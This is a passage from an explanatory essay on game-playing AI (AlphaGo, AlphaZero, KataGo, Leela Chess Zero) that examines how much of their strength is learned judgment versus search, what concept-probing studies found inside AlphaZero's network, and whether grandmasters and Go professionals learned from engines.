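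Intuition can also mean a sense of who stands better, and AlphaGo did rely on that. In the film, a DeepMind researcher says during the first game that the longest lines in its search typically went more than 50 moves ahead. But depth alone could not have shown that move 37 was good, because the move sets up no capture that either works or fails. The plausible replies are few and fairly easy to foresee, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting stones will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. No search can work through all the continuations that far, so at some point the program had to rely on a learned estimate that these positions were good for Black.

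AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzes the game with KataGo, a stronger, open-source Go engine that learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. KataGo's preferred line starts with a different exchange of moves and then plays exactly the same shoulder hit. The network in a more recent version gives the move a prior of about 25% in the actual position, some 2,500 times what AlphaGo's imitative policy gave it, so the move would be an immediate candidate even without search.

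This is expected, because the training loop can teach a network to suggest immediately a move that once took a long search to find. Move 37 therefore counts as calculation for AlphaGo, which needed a search to find it, and as intuition for KataGo, for which it is an ordinary candidate.

KataGo's analysis also makes the move look less important. Its estimate of who is winning barely changes over Move 37 and the next few moves, other moves were about equally good, and Lee's reply was sound. Although Move 37 did not decide the game, it was a good move that the best players of the time would have rejected on sight, which is evidence that AlphaGo's judgment went beyond theirs in this kind of position.

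### How strong is the network alone?

Turning off an engine's search tests how much of its strength is judgment, which one famous move cannot show. Silver and colleagues ran this test on the fully trained AlphaGo Zero. The raw network evaluated each position once and played the move with the highest prior probability. They entered it alongside the complete program in the tournament with five seconds per move.

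| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That prediction is too extreme to check, but the network would almost never win.

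The raw network was still very good. Its rating implies a score of about 37% against the program that beat the European champion 5–0, which ran on 176 graphics processors and searched before every move, but only about 2% against the version that beat Lee. The argument from game engines begins with the claim that they judge positions better than the best human experts. That claim needs some care, because although the complete AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any human player, these ratings do not show that the network was also stronger without search.

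The comparison is also slightly unfair to the network, because professionals calculate too. Lee had two hours for the game and spent much of that time reading out variations. The closest human equivalent of a raw network is a professional who must play the first move that comes to mind, and the network would probably do well against such a player.

The 5,185 points cannot be divided into 3,055 for judgment and 2,130 for calculation, because a better network makes the same search stronger, as the gains from AlphaGo Zero's network design showed. The raw player also followed only the network's policy and ignored its value estimates, which probably mattered more for Move 37.

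### Chess without search

AlphaGo Zero's designers built its network to guide a search. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, describes a network trained to play chess well without searching. The team took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a conventional engine with a very strong search, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the winning chances after each legal move in every position. This gave them about 15 billion examples, which they used to train a transformer with 270 million adjustable numbers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind modern language models. To choose a move, the program uses the network to predict the winning chance after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest chance.

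The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Against programs on the site, its rating was only about 2,300. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win. They also warn that the two groups of players seldom meet, so the ratings may not be comparable.

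The network could spoil winning positions. When it rated many moves as certain to win, nothing in those ratings favored the quickest, so it could keep making moves without finishing the game. The team let Stockfish choose among the top moves in some of these positions, so the network's play was not entirely free of search.

Their tournament between programs provides chess figures to compare with those for Go. AlphaZero's policy alone rated about 1,620, and its value output, used to compare the positions one move ahead, rated about 1,850. The new network rated about 2,300, and AlphaZero with 400 simulations a move about 2,500. A larger network with suitable training can evidently do much of what AlphaZero needed search to do, though Stockfish, limited to 50 milliseconds, was still well ahead at about 2,700.

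The result is weaker evidence about learning through practice than it may seem, because the network never played a training game. It learned only from numbers that Stockfish's search had produced for each position in the training set. The experiment does show that a network can learn from a large amount of calculation and then approximate the answers without searching.

### Look-ahead inside a network

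An engine may still calculate with its tree search turned off. Its network passes a position through many layers before producing a move, and it could use some of them to work out what happens next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) tests for this in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study what it uses each square for.

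"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela's network on puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. Each solution consisted of a move, the opponent's reply and a second move. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position in which the correct first move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions, copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one, and measured how far the probability of the correct first move fell. The square where the second move would land was one of the most important on the board. It should have mattered little if the network judged the first move only by its immediate appearance.

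Jenner and colleagues found parts of the network that carried information from the square of a future move back to the square of the first move, and disabling the main one made the network worse at choosing the first move. They also trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the second move from the network's internal numbers. The probe was right 92% of the time in positions where the network had found a single best line.

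The copying experiment is the most convincing evidence because changing the numbers changed the output, which shows that they matter to the network's choice. A probe can find information that a network carries but never uses. The experiment does not show that the network runs anything like AlphaZero's tree search, which compares thousands of lines and revises its estimates as it goes. The puzzles were also tactical, selected because look-ahead was likely to help, so the finding is weak evidence about quiet positions.

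*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found signs that the same network uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead and sometimes represents more than one possible line. How far ahead the network looks depends heavily on the position.

These experiments make "raw network" a poor synonym for "intuition", because at least one strong network does a limited amount of calculation while producing its initial output. Nobody has shown the same for the networks that played in Seoul, which were smaller and of an older type, but a network's speed does not prove that it works by recognising familiar patterns.

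### Do the players' explanations explain it?

Fan changed his mind about Move 37 within about ten seconds. He said he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and in the film he compares the result to a network with links everywhere. Baker and Fan later described AlphaGo's style more generally. They write that players cannot measure influence exactly, but the value network takes in every stone at once, so the program can turn local influence into an advantage across the whole board. This description fits Move 37 well, although they don't discuss the move.

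By 2019 Fan had a different explanation. In his contribution to the Barbican Centre's exhibition, he attributes the move to AlphaGo's freedom from human tradition and teaching. That would fit AlphaGo Zero, but the program in Seoul had learned from human games. The prior it learned from those games gave the move a probability of one in ten thousand, so it found the move despite what it had learned from people.

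Fan's first explanation is more plausible, but it accounts for why Move 37 is good, while people usually ask why AlphaGo chose it. Fan may well have found what makes the move good, but a professional looking at the board cannot see how the program selected it. His explanation also accounts for AlphaGo's choice only if the value network was responding to the same links between stones that he saw.

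There are reasons for doubt even about the first question. Fan had spent five months playing against AlphaGo and had learned to respect it, so he had good reason to look for merit in whatever it played. Stones on a Go board are nearly always related somehow, so an explanation that mentions their relations is empty unless it also rules something out, for instance by identifying which fifth-line shoulder hits are bad.

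Fan's explanation could be tested with a modern engine. If the move is good because of particular black stones, shifting one of them should lower KataGo's estimate of the move, and shifting an irrelevant stone should not. The explanation could also be tested on people, who should get better at telling good fifth-line shoulder hits from bad ones in new positions after hearing it. Fan reported neither test. Until someone runs them, his account is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis that he formed after seeing the move.

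AlphaGo's records would explain part of the choice. They would show that the lines beginning with Move 37 averaged better results than the alternatives, and someone could play those lines through on a board. But that person still wouldn't know why the value network rated the positions at the end of those lines so highly. To explain the ratings, we would need to find out what the network detects in a position, and the moves it plays are only indirect evidence of that.

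## AlphaZero's chess style and the concepts inside its network

Researchers have a better chance of finding out what a network detects in a chess position than in a Go position. Chess players have names for many features of a position, and programmers of conventional engines have turned many of these into formulas, so researchers can check a network for one feature at a time. AlphaZero is a good engine to check because it was trained without human games. It also beat Stockfish, which relied on such formulas, while often giving material less weight than Stockfish did.

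### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind published the first match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in December 2017. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none, according to the preliminary paper by Silver and colleagues. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 70 million.

Critics objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to spend longer on critical moves. It had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. It was also the 2016 championship version instead of the latest one, and it played without a strong book of prepared openings. Other results in the preliminary paper give some reason to doubt that AlphaZero was unbeatable, since it won 290 and lost 24 of 1,200 further games that started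 from 12 popular human openings.

Silver and colleagues answered most of these objections in their final paper. AlphaZero won the longer match by 155 games to 6, with 839 draws. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. AlphaZero also won matches by a large margin against the newest version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book.

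With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 52 Elo points. The critics were therefore probably right about the size of the margin, though several conditions changed at once. They were wrong if they thought that fair conditions would reverse the result.

In the second match AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time, and so examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. AlphaZero did more computing than these counts suggest, because each evaluation passes through a large neural network, and it ran on four specialised chips that Stockfish could not have used. The comparison shows that AlphaZero relied much more than Stockfish on judging each position well, and much less on examining many positions.

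### A queen shut in the corner

Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games with DeepMind's help. In *Game Changer* (2019), they describe how AlphaZero gives up material to make its own pieces more active or its opponent's less active. It often advances a rook's pawn, one of the two that start at the edge of the board, up to the enemy king, and it takes particular care to restrict that king's movements.

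A game they call "Risky rooks", from the 2017 match, shows all of these habits. AlphaZero played White. Chess notation labels the columns a to h from White's left and the rows 1 to 8 from White's side.

AlphaZero gave up a pawn in the opening. On moves 31, 36 and 42 it advanced its rook's pawn to h4, h5 and h6, where the pawn guarded g7, a square beside Black's king. On move 44 it let Stockfish's queen take a second pawn, then attacked the queen with a rook. The queen retreated to the corner square h8, and the game continued:

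- **46.Qb4 Nc5.** White's queen attacks a rook on e7, and Black's knight blocks the attack.
- **47.Rxc5 bxc5.** AlphaZero gives up a rook for the knight. Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, a magazine column about the book, calls the knight Black's only useful active piece.
- **48.Qh4 Rde8.** White's queen attacks the same rook from the other side, and Black protects it.
- **49.Rf6 Rf8.** White's rook closes the diagonal along which Black's queen could have left the corner.
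- **50.Qf4.** White's queen continues to protect the rook.

The position is now as follows, with White's pieces in capitals and Black's in small letters (N would be a knight, but none are left):

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  r  k  q
7  p  .  .  p  r  p  .  p
6  .  .  .  .  .  R  p  P
5  .  .  p  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  Q  .  .
3  .  B  .  .  .  .  P  .
2  P  .  .  .  .  P  K  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
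   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Black has 25 points of material to White's 21 by the usual count. But Black's queen, worth nine of those points, has only two legal moves. It can go to g7, where the pawn on h6 can capture it, or take the rook on f6, where White's queen can capture it. Black's king has no legal moves. Stockfish eventually gave up its queen for the rook on move 56 and resigned after White's 60th move.

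Sadler reports that his own conventional engines also choose the queen's retreat to the corner when they analyse for six hours or more. Black was already under pressure, so perhaps every other move was worse. The engines' formulas may also have given too small a penalty for a queen that would be stuck for the rest of the game.

Human players had used similar ideas before. Sadler and Regan compare White's 49th move to one that Judit Polgar played against Laurent Fressinet in 2000, when she used her queen to pin down his king and a rook in the same corner. They also find parallels with Magnus Carlsen's play. In the column, Keene likens AlphaZero's aggressive, sacrificial style to Kasparov's.

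A second game, from the later match, is harder to reconcile with ordinary human judgment. AlphaZero, playing Black, gave away an advanced pawn that Sadler considered one of its strongest assets. While White's knight went to capture it, AlphaZero pushed its pawns on the other side of the board and confined White's king to the corner. Sadler had expected a different plan and writes that this one took him "completely by surprise". He could explain the plan well afterwards, but Fan Hui could also explain Move 37 after seeing it.

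The games that made AlphaZero's style famous are not a random sample. The preliminary paper prints ten games, all wins for AlphaZero, from a 100-game match in which 72 games were draws. Spectacular wins are most likely to contain a memorable sacrifice, so they may exaggerate how often AlphaZero played this way. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether it detects king safety or mobility in general.

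### How to look for a concept in a network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched for human concepts throughout the network and its training. The team included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They defined a concept as any formula that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others come from Stockfish 8, which has separate formulas for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. The team wrote another 116, many for specific patterns of pieces or pawns.

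The study then proceeded in five steps:

1. The team trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million training steps and saved copies of the network along the way.
2. They drew 100,000 human games at random from ChessBase, a large archive, and removed duplicate positions. For most concepts they used 100,000 of the remaining positions for training and another 30,000 for testing.
3. They calculated the value of each concept in each position, using its formula.
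4. They ran the same positions through the saved networks and recorded the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each produces 16,384 activations.
5. For every combination of concept, layer and training step, they trained a separate probe to predict the concept from the activations. AlphaZero's own network stayed fixed.

The probe is deliberately simple. For a concept with a range of values, it predicts

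g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the *z*'s are a layer's activations, and the *w*'s and *b* are numbers that the probe learns. Training looks for the *w*'s that make the average squared error small, but it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute sizes. The penalty pushes most of them to zero, so the probe is sparse, meaning that it uses only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the same kind of sum into a probability.

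A probe that only computes a weighted sum can calculate very little by itself, so if it predicts king safety accurately, the network must already have done most of the calculation. A more powerful probe could calculate king safety itself from the positions of the pieces, so its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero.

The team scored each probe on the test positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

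where *c* is the true value of the concept, *g* is the prediction and c̄ is the average value. Suppose four positions have true values of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the probe predicts 1, 1, −1 and −1. Its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 0, every time would give squared errors of 10, so r² is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing the average gives 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 0 for 50% accuracy and 1 for 100%.

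Some concepts are easy to read from the board itself, so a high score has to be compared with a baseline. The team therefore also trained probes on the network's raw input and on an untrained network with random settings. The trained network can rearrange the information in the input so that a weighted sum can use it, and the probes measure that change. It cannot add information about a position, because everything a concept depends on is already in the input.

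### What the network learned, and when

Many human concepts became readable during training. For many of these, the probes scored poorly until about 32,000 training steps, then improved quickly. Scores usually rose from layer to layer through the first half of the network and then levelled off. A longer preliminary version, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that the probes could predict even Stockfish's overall score for a position, with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer after 64,000 steps. A few concepts never became readable, especially ones about pawns. The probe's design may explain this, because pawns are numerous and a sparse probe can use only a few activations.

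The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score included 12 test positions that it rated far better for White than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two engines search. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the captures still to come.

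The team also tried the reverse, predicting the network's value output from the concepts. When their formula included only the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. When they included more concepts, material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

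Kramnik reached similar conclusions before he saw the other results, by watching games between versions from different stages of training. He could describe much of what the network had gained in ordinary chess terms. He thought that the 16,000-step version judged material crudely and that the 32,000-step version judged it soundly. That difference was decisive, since the later version won all 100 games between the two. He also thought that the 64,000-step version judged king safety better, and that the 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would work.

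For some concepts, the match with Stockfish grew closer and then weakened. After about 100,000 training steps, the probes became worse at predicting Stockfish's material score from the later layers. They also became worse at predicting its threats score as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's material score is more elaborate than a piece count, and its threats score combines the threats on the board with an estimate of how serious they are.

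AlphaZero may have weighted these things differently, or it may have stored them in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Probes could still predict specific threats well, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. This makes it more likely that AlphaZero still detected threats but weighted them differently from Stockfish. The decline is therefore some evidence that its judgment moved away from the formulas people had written.

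AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, while the human range widened over history. The earliest recorded players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later generations added alternatives. AlphaZero's policy began by giving all 20 legal first moves about the same probability, then came to favor some of them. Measured in bits by McGrath and colleagues, the spread of human first moves rose from 0.33 in games before 1800 to 1.87 by the end of the 20th century, which is like going from 1.3 equally popular moves to 3.7. AlphaZero's spread fell from 4.32 bits to 2.86, or from 20 equally likely moves to about seven.

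Part of the difference arises because the archive contains games by fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its time as a complete beginner. AlphaZero also arrived at many familiar moves. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the four most popular replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% of its policy's probability to 80%.

### Reading a concept is not the same as using it

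A probe's success shows only that a concept correlates with the activations, not that the network uses it. The network might instead represent something else that usually accompanies the concept. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two will usually occur together there too.

Predicting the value output from concepts has the same weakness. The concepts may predict the output very well even if the network doesn't use them to compute it.

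The usual remedy is to change one thing and see what happens, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen standing between its own king and an enemy piece. Moving the queen out of danger of capture would expose the king to check, so two concepts would change at once. Researchers can alter the activations directly, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela's network, but a large change may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in play, which may make the output meaningless.

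The probes also accounted for only part of the network. Their scores typically stopped rising around the tenth of 20 layers, which suggests that the later layers either choose moves or calculate things outside the list of concepts. The team also split the activations into recurring patterns without naming any concepts first, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

### Silence is weak evidence

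AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, outputs only move probabilities and an expected result, so it cannot give reasons for its moves. It also cannot state things that people explain easily. Any beginner's book explains that a rook is worth more than a knight, and McGrath and colleagues recovered roughly the usual piece values from AlphaZero's evaluations, but AlphaZero can no more state those values than explain its deepest sacrifice. Its inability to explain therefore gives no information about which parts of its knowledge people could put into words.

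A fair test would need a system that can produce sentences and has been trained to explain its judgment accurately. If that system still failed to explain its judgment, the judgment might be hard to put into words, or the part that produces the sentences might be at fault. Sadler and Regan write only that AlphaZero "cannot yet explain to us directly" what it has learned, and they report that Hassabis expects new tools to make this possible.

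AlphaZero's network never saw a human game, yet probes found activations in it that match material, mobility, king safety and many other concepts that players already name. These results are better evidence about what the network learned than its inability to explain its moves, and they count against the strongest claims that such knowledge can't be put into words. They suggest that the concepts describe something in chess itself and are not just a human way of talking about it. They also support the claim that a machine can learn expert knowledge through practice without anyone stating the rules of good play.

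But these results do not show that most of AlphaZero's judgment consists of familiar concepts. An r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's score means that a probe could largely reconstruct that score from AlphaZero's network, not that Stockfish's concepts account for three quarters of AlphaZero's own evaluation. The team also needed a formula for each concept before testing for it, so the probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. Finding unnamed concepts requires other methods, such as those in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which extracted new concepts from AlphaZero for four grandmasters to study.

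### Naming the factors and weighing them

Someone can accept all of the probing results and still believe that AlphaZero's judgment cannot be put into words. Every club player can name material, mobility and king safety. The skill lies in knowing how much each matters in a given position, and a list of concepts does not contain that knowledge.

Stockfish 8's evaluation is easy to explain because its formula mostly adds up separate terms. Sadler and Regan print the breakdown for one middlegame position. King safety contributes +79 points for White, the activity of particular pieces +26, material −52 and pawns −28. Several smaller items bring the total to −8, which is almost level. Anyone can see from the breakdown that White's safer king roughly makes up for being behind in material and having worse pawns.

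In AlphaZero's network, one factor can change how much another matters. Matthew Lai, one of its developers, told Sadler and Regan that a conventional engine applies a concept such as mobility in nearly every position, so its programmers must give the concept a low weight to avoid serious errors where it matters little. A neural network can learn to give it a high weight only where it matters a lot. In "Risky rooks", Black's lack of mobility made a nine-point queen almost worthless, which a fixed weight for mobility would be unlikely to capture.

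McGrath and colleagues calculated one weight per concept for a whole collection of positions. These weights describe AlphaZero's average priorities, so they cannot explain exceptions to them.

The engine's records don't supply the missing reasons either. Sadler and Regan print the first stage of AlphaZero's search in another game against Stockfish. The policy gave a bishop move a prior of 30% and a pawn move, 30.d5, only 10%. After a search of just 64 positions, the pawn move had an expected score of 87%, against 60% for the bishop move, and AlphaZero eventually played 30.d5. The numbers are complete and exact, but a reader can't tell from them what made the pawn move so promising.

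This is a good objection, but it shows only that a list of concepts is incomplete. People can also put some judgments about weight into words. One example is "A queen that cannot leave the corner is not worth nine points", which explains a good deal about "Risky rooks". It needs qualifications about how long the queen will be stuck and what the opponent can do in the meantime. In a quiet position, where a dozen slight advantages affect one another, an accurate statement might need so many qualifications that no player could use it. That is the most plausible form of the claim that AlphaZero's judgment cannot be put into words, and the probing study does not settle whether it is true.

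Some of AlphaZero's preferences may have no good reason behind them. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the policies' recommendations for Black in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Two of the networks assigned a prior of more than 85% to a pawn move, 3…a6, and the other two assigned about 90% to a knight move, 3…Nf6, the Berlin defence. Many experts consider the moves equally good, and the disagreement between the networks supports that view. If the experts are right, each network's strong preference is an accident of its training that chess knowledge can't explain.

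## What human players have learned from engines

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that chess players had already defined. To find others, researchers have to start from the engine's own choices and then check whether people can use the ideas behind them. To check this, one team taught grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero and measured whether the grandmasters chose better moves. Others examined professional Go games to see whether players improved once they had strong engines to study.

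### A plan that is hard to name

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the final account of the study with four grandmasters. In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players, according to the paper, would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1 and begins moving White's pieces to the other side of the board. In the main line of its search, which appears in the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a rook goes to c2, a bishop to a4 and, seven moves after Qc1, a knight to b3.

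The plan takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to regroup, but by AlphaZero's calculations it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that it is difficult to label such concepts "without oversimplifying them". Their method works without labels because it represents a concept as a list of weights on the activations in one layer of the network.

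### Separating the chosen line from worse ones

The team began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Both versions came from late in training, so the difference between them was probably hard to learn. For each position, the team ran the tree search and kept the line AlphaZero chose, along with worse lines the search had explored. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

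They then passed the positions along each line through the network and solved the following problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here *z⁺ₜ* lists one layer's activations *t* moves into the chosen line, *z⁻ₜ* lists the same activations for a worse line, and *T* is the length of the lines. The concept is *v*, a list of weights, one for each activation. A position's score is *v·z*, the weighted sum of its activations. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small makes *v* sparse, like the probes in the earlier study.

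For plans that work by preventing something, the team reversed the inequality. They also compared the chosen line with worse lines that branched off a few moves later, which adds constraints and makes an accidental solution less likely.

A *v* of all zeros satisfies every constraint but is useless, so a working version of the problem must require a minimum gap between the two scores. Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and a layer has only three activations. One move into the lines, subtracting the worse line's activations from the chosen line's gives 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Two moves in, the differences are 2, −1 and 0.5. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times. The smallest solution is *v* = (1, 0, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 2.

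The layer from which Schut and colleagues took many of their concepts has 16,384 activations, so it is easy to find weights that fit the lines from one position but mean nothing in any other. The team therefore put every candidate concept through two filters.

### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

To test whether a candidate was useful, the team collected more positions, which they call prototypes, in which the same *v* separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

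Students learned quickly from the concepts that remained. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student matched the final version's moves on the test positions as often as a network that had trained through self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 further steps. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students that trained on prototypes also did better on random test positions, so some of their improvement may have come from the prototypes being better teaching material in general, rather than from the concept they shared.

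The other filter was for novelty. The team recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and for positions from grandmasters' games, and worked out the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild *v* as a combination of directions from each set:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left by the first filter, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

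Novelty in this sense is a statistical property and may not correspond to a new idea about chess. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, which Schut and colleagues take as a sign of concepts missing from human play. But the network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it might represent positions like those in more detail for that reason alone. Grandmasters would have to judge whether a surviving concept contains anything new to them.

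### Twelve to sixteen puzzles each

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's account of the study. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first chose a move in every position without help. Then they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

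Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice, so each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The table follows the preprint for the fourth player. The published version gives that player's final score as 7 of 15, or 47%.

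All four players improved, and together they went from 25% to about 47%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. Their counts don't support that precision. The players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts. No set of whole-number changes matching these counts has an ordinary standard error below 0.3. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is a good deal weaker than the paper suggests.

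It is harder to say what the players learned, because no control group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first two rounds may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They think players of this calibre look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a player who had just seen a dozen natural moves marked wrong would surely become more suspicious of natural moves. The team trained some of the student networks on random positions as a comparison, and a similar comparison would have been just as useful for people.

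The scoring also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative scored nothing. In the last round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another, which also scored nothing. But one player got full credit for finding AlphaZero's pawn move g4 before any teaching, despite admitting afterwards that a later queen move in the same plan "didn't occur to me".

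The blogger at Lichess doubts that a missing concept was the problem. He argues that strong players often see a familiar idea in the position but reject it because they miss a move in the variations or find it difficult to weigh against other ideas. One of the preprint's final puzzles fits this well, because a grandmaster found the right idea but misjudged where it led. He considered AlphaZero's move, a4, and rejected it because Black could answer with a rook move to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's search included the same rook move but evaluated the rook as misplaced on c5.

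### Reasons for the moves but not for the grouping

The players could often explain AlphaZero's moves once they had seen them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero's solution was to play it to g5 first, provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then move the bishop back to e3. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in that pawn's location. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

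After seeing the lines, the grandmaster wrote that the pawn on h6 made Black's planned advance on the f-column less effective and gave White a target for his own pawn attack. These are ordinary chess reasons that any club player can follow, and they are specific enough to be proved wrong.

In another, quite different puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2, preparing to advance a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster also explained this move, saying that it keeps a knight out of e4 and protects a pawn, but nobody explained why the two puzzles belong together. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use tactical details to improve the pieces and hold back the opponent, and they found statistical links between this concept and two familiar ones, space and recapturing. They concede that exactly what the examples have in common may not be immediately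 clear.

In both positions, the network may use a single idea that chess vocabulary cannot express concisely, or *v* may combine several ideas that happen to occur together. The method looks for the smallest set of weights, which makes the second possibility less likely but does not rule it out. A better test than naming the concept would be whether players can learn to identify new positions that exemplify it. The grandmasters chose moves and commented on their thinking, but nobody asked them to sort positions.

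### Seven decades of professional Go

The evidence from Go covers far more people, though nobody controlled what they studied. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to judge each move, generating 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision. Their decision-quality index is

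100% − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the index is 97. The analysis covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found that most of the learning occurred there.

The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Every professional gained access to engines at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group of players without them. But the rise came so abruptly after such a long flat stretch that it is hard to think of another cause.

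Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from every previous game in their database. They found the first move that made the game's sequence of moves new and subtracted its number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scores 50 and one that became new at move 20 scores 40. Scores drifted down for decades, because new sequences come later as the database grows, but jumped after the engines arrived.

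The paper's regression suggests that novel moves nearly caught up with familiar ones, which is a more modest result than the title's implication that novelty caused the improvement. Before the engines, a novel move scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than a familiar one, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves then improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, so novel moves were still slightly worse on average, by 0.09 points. The paper leaves open whether more novelty led to better decisions.

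### Copying or understanding

Both changes could have a dull explanation, which is that professionals learned the engines' moves by heart. A move copied from a private session with an engine would be better than the old move, and it would look new in a database of human games. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways:

- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice. The quality of those moves rose too.
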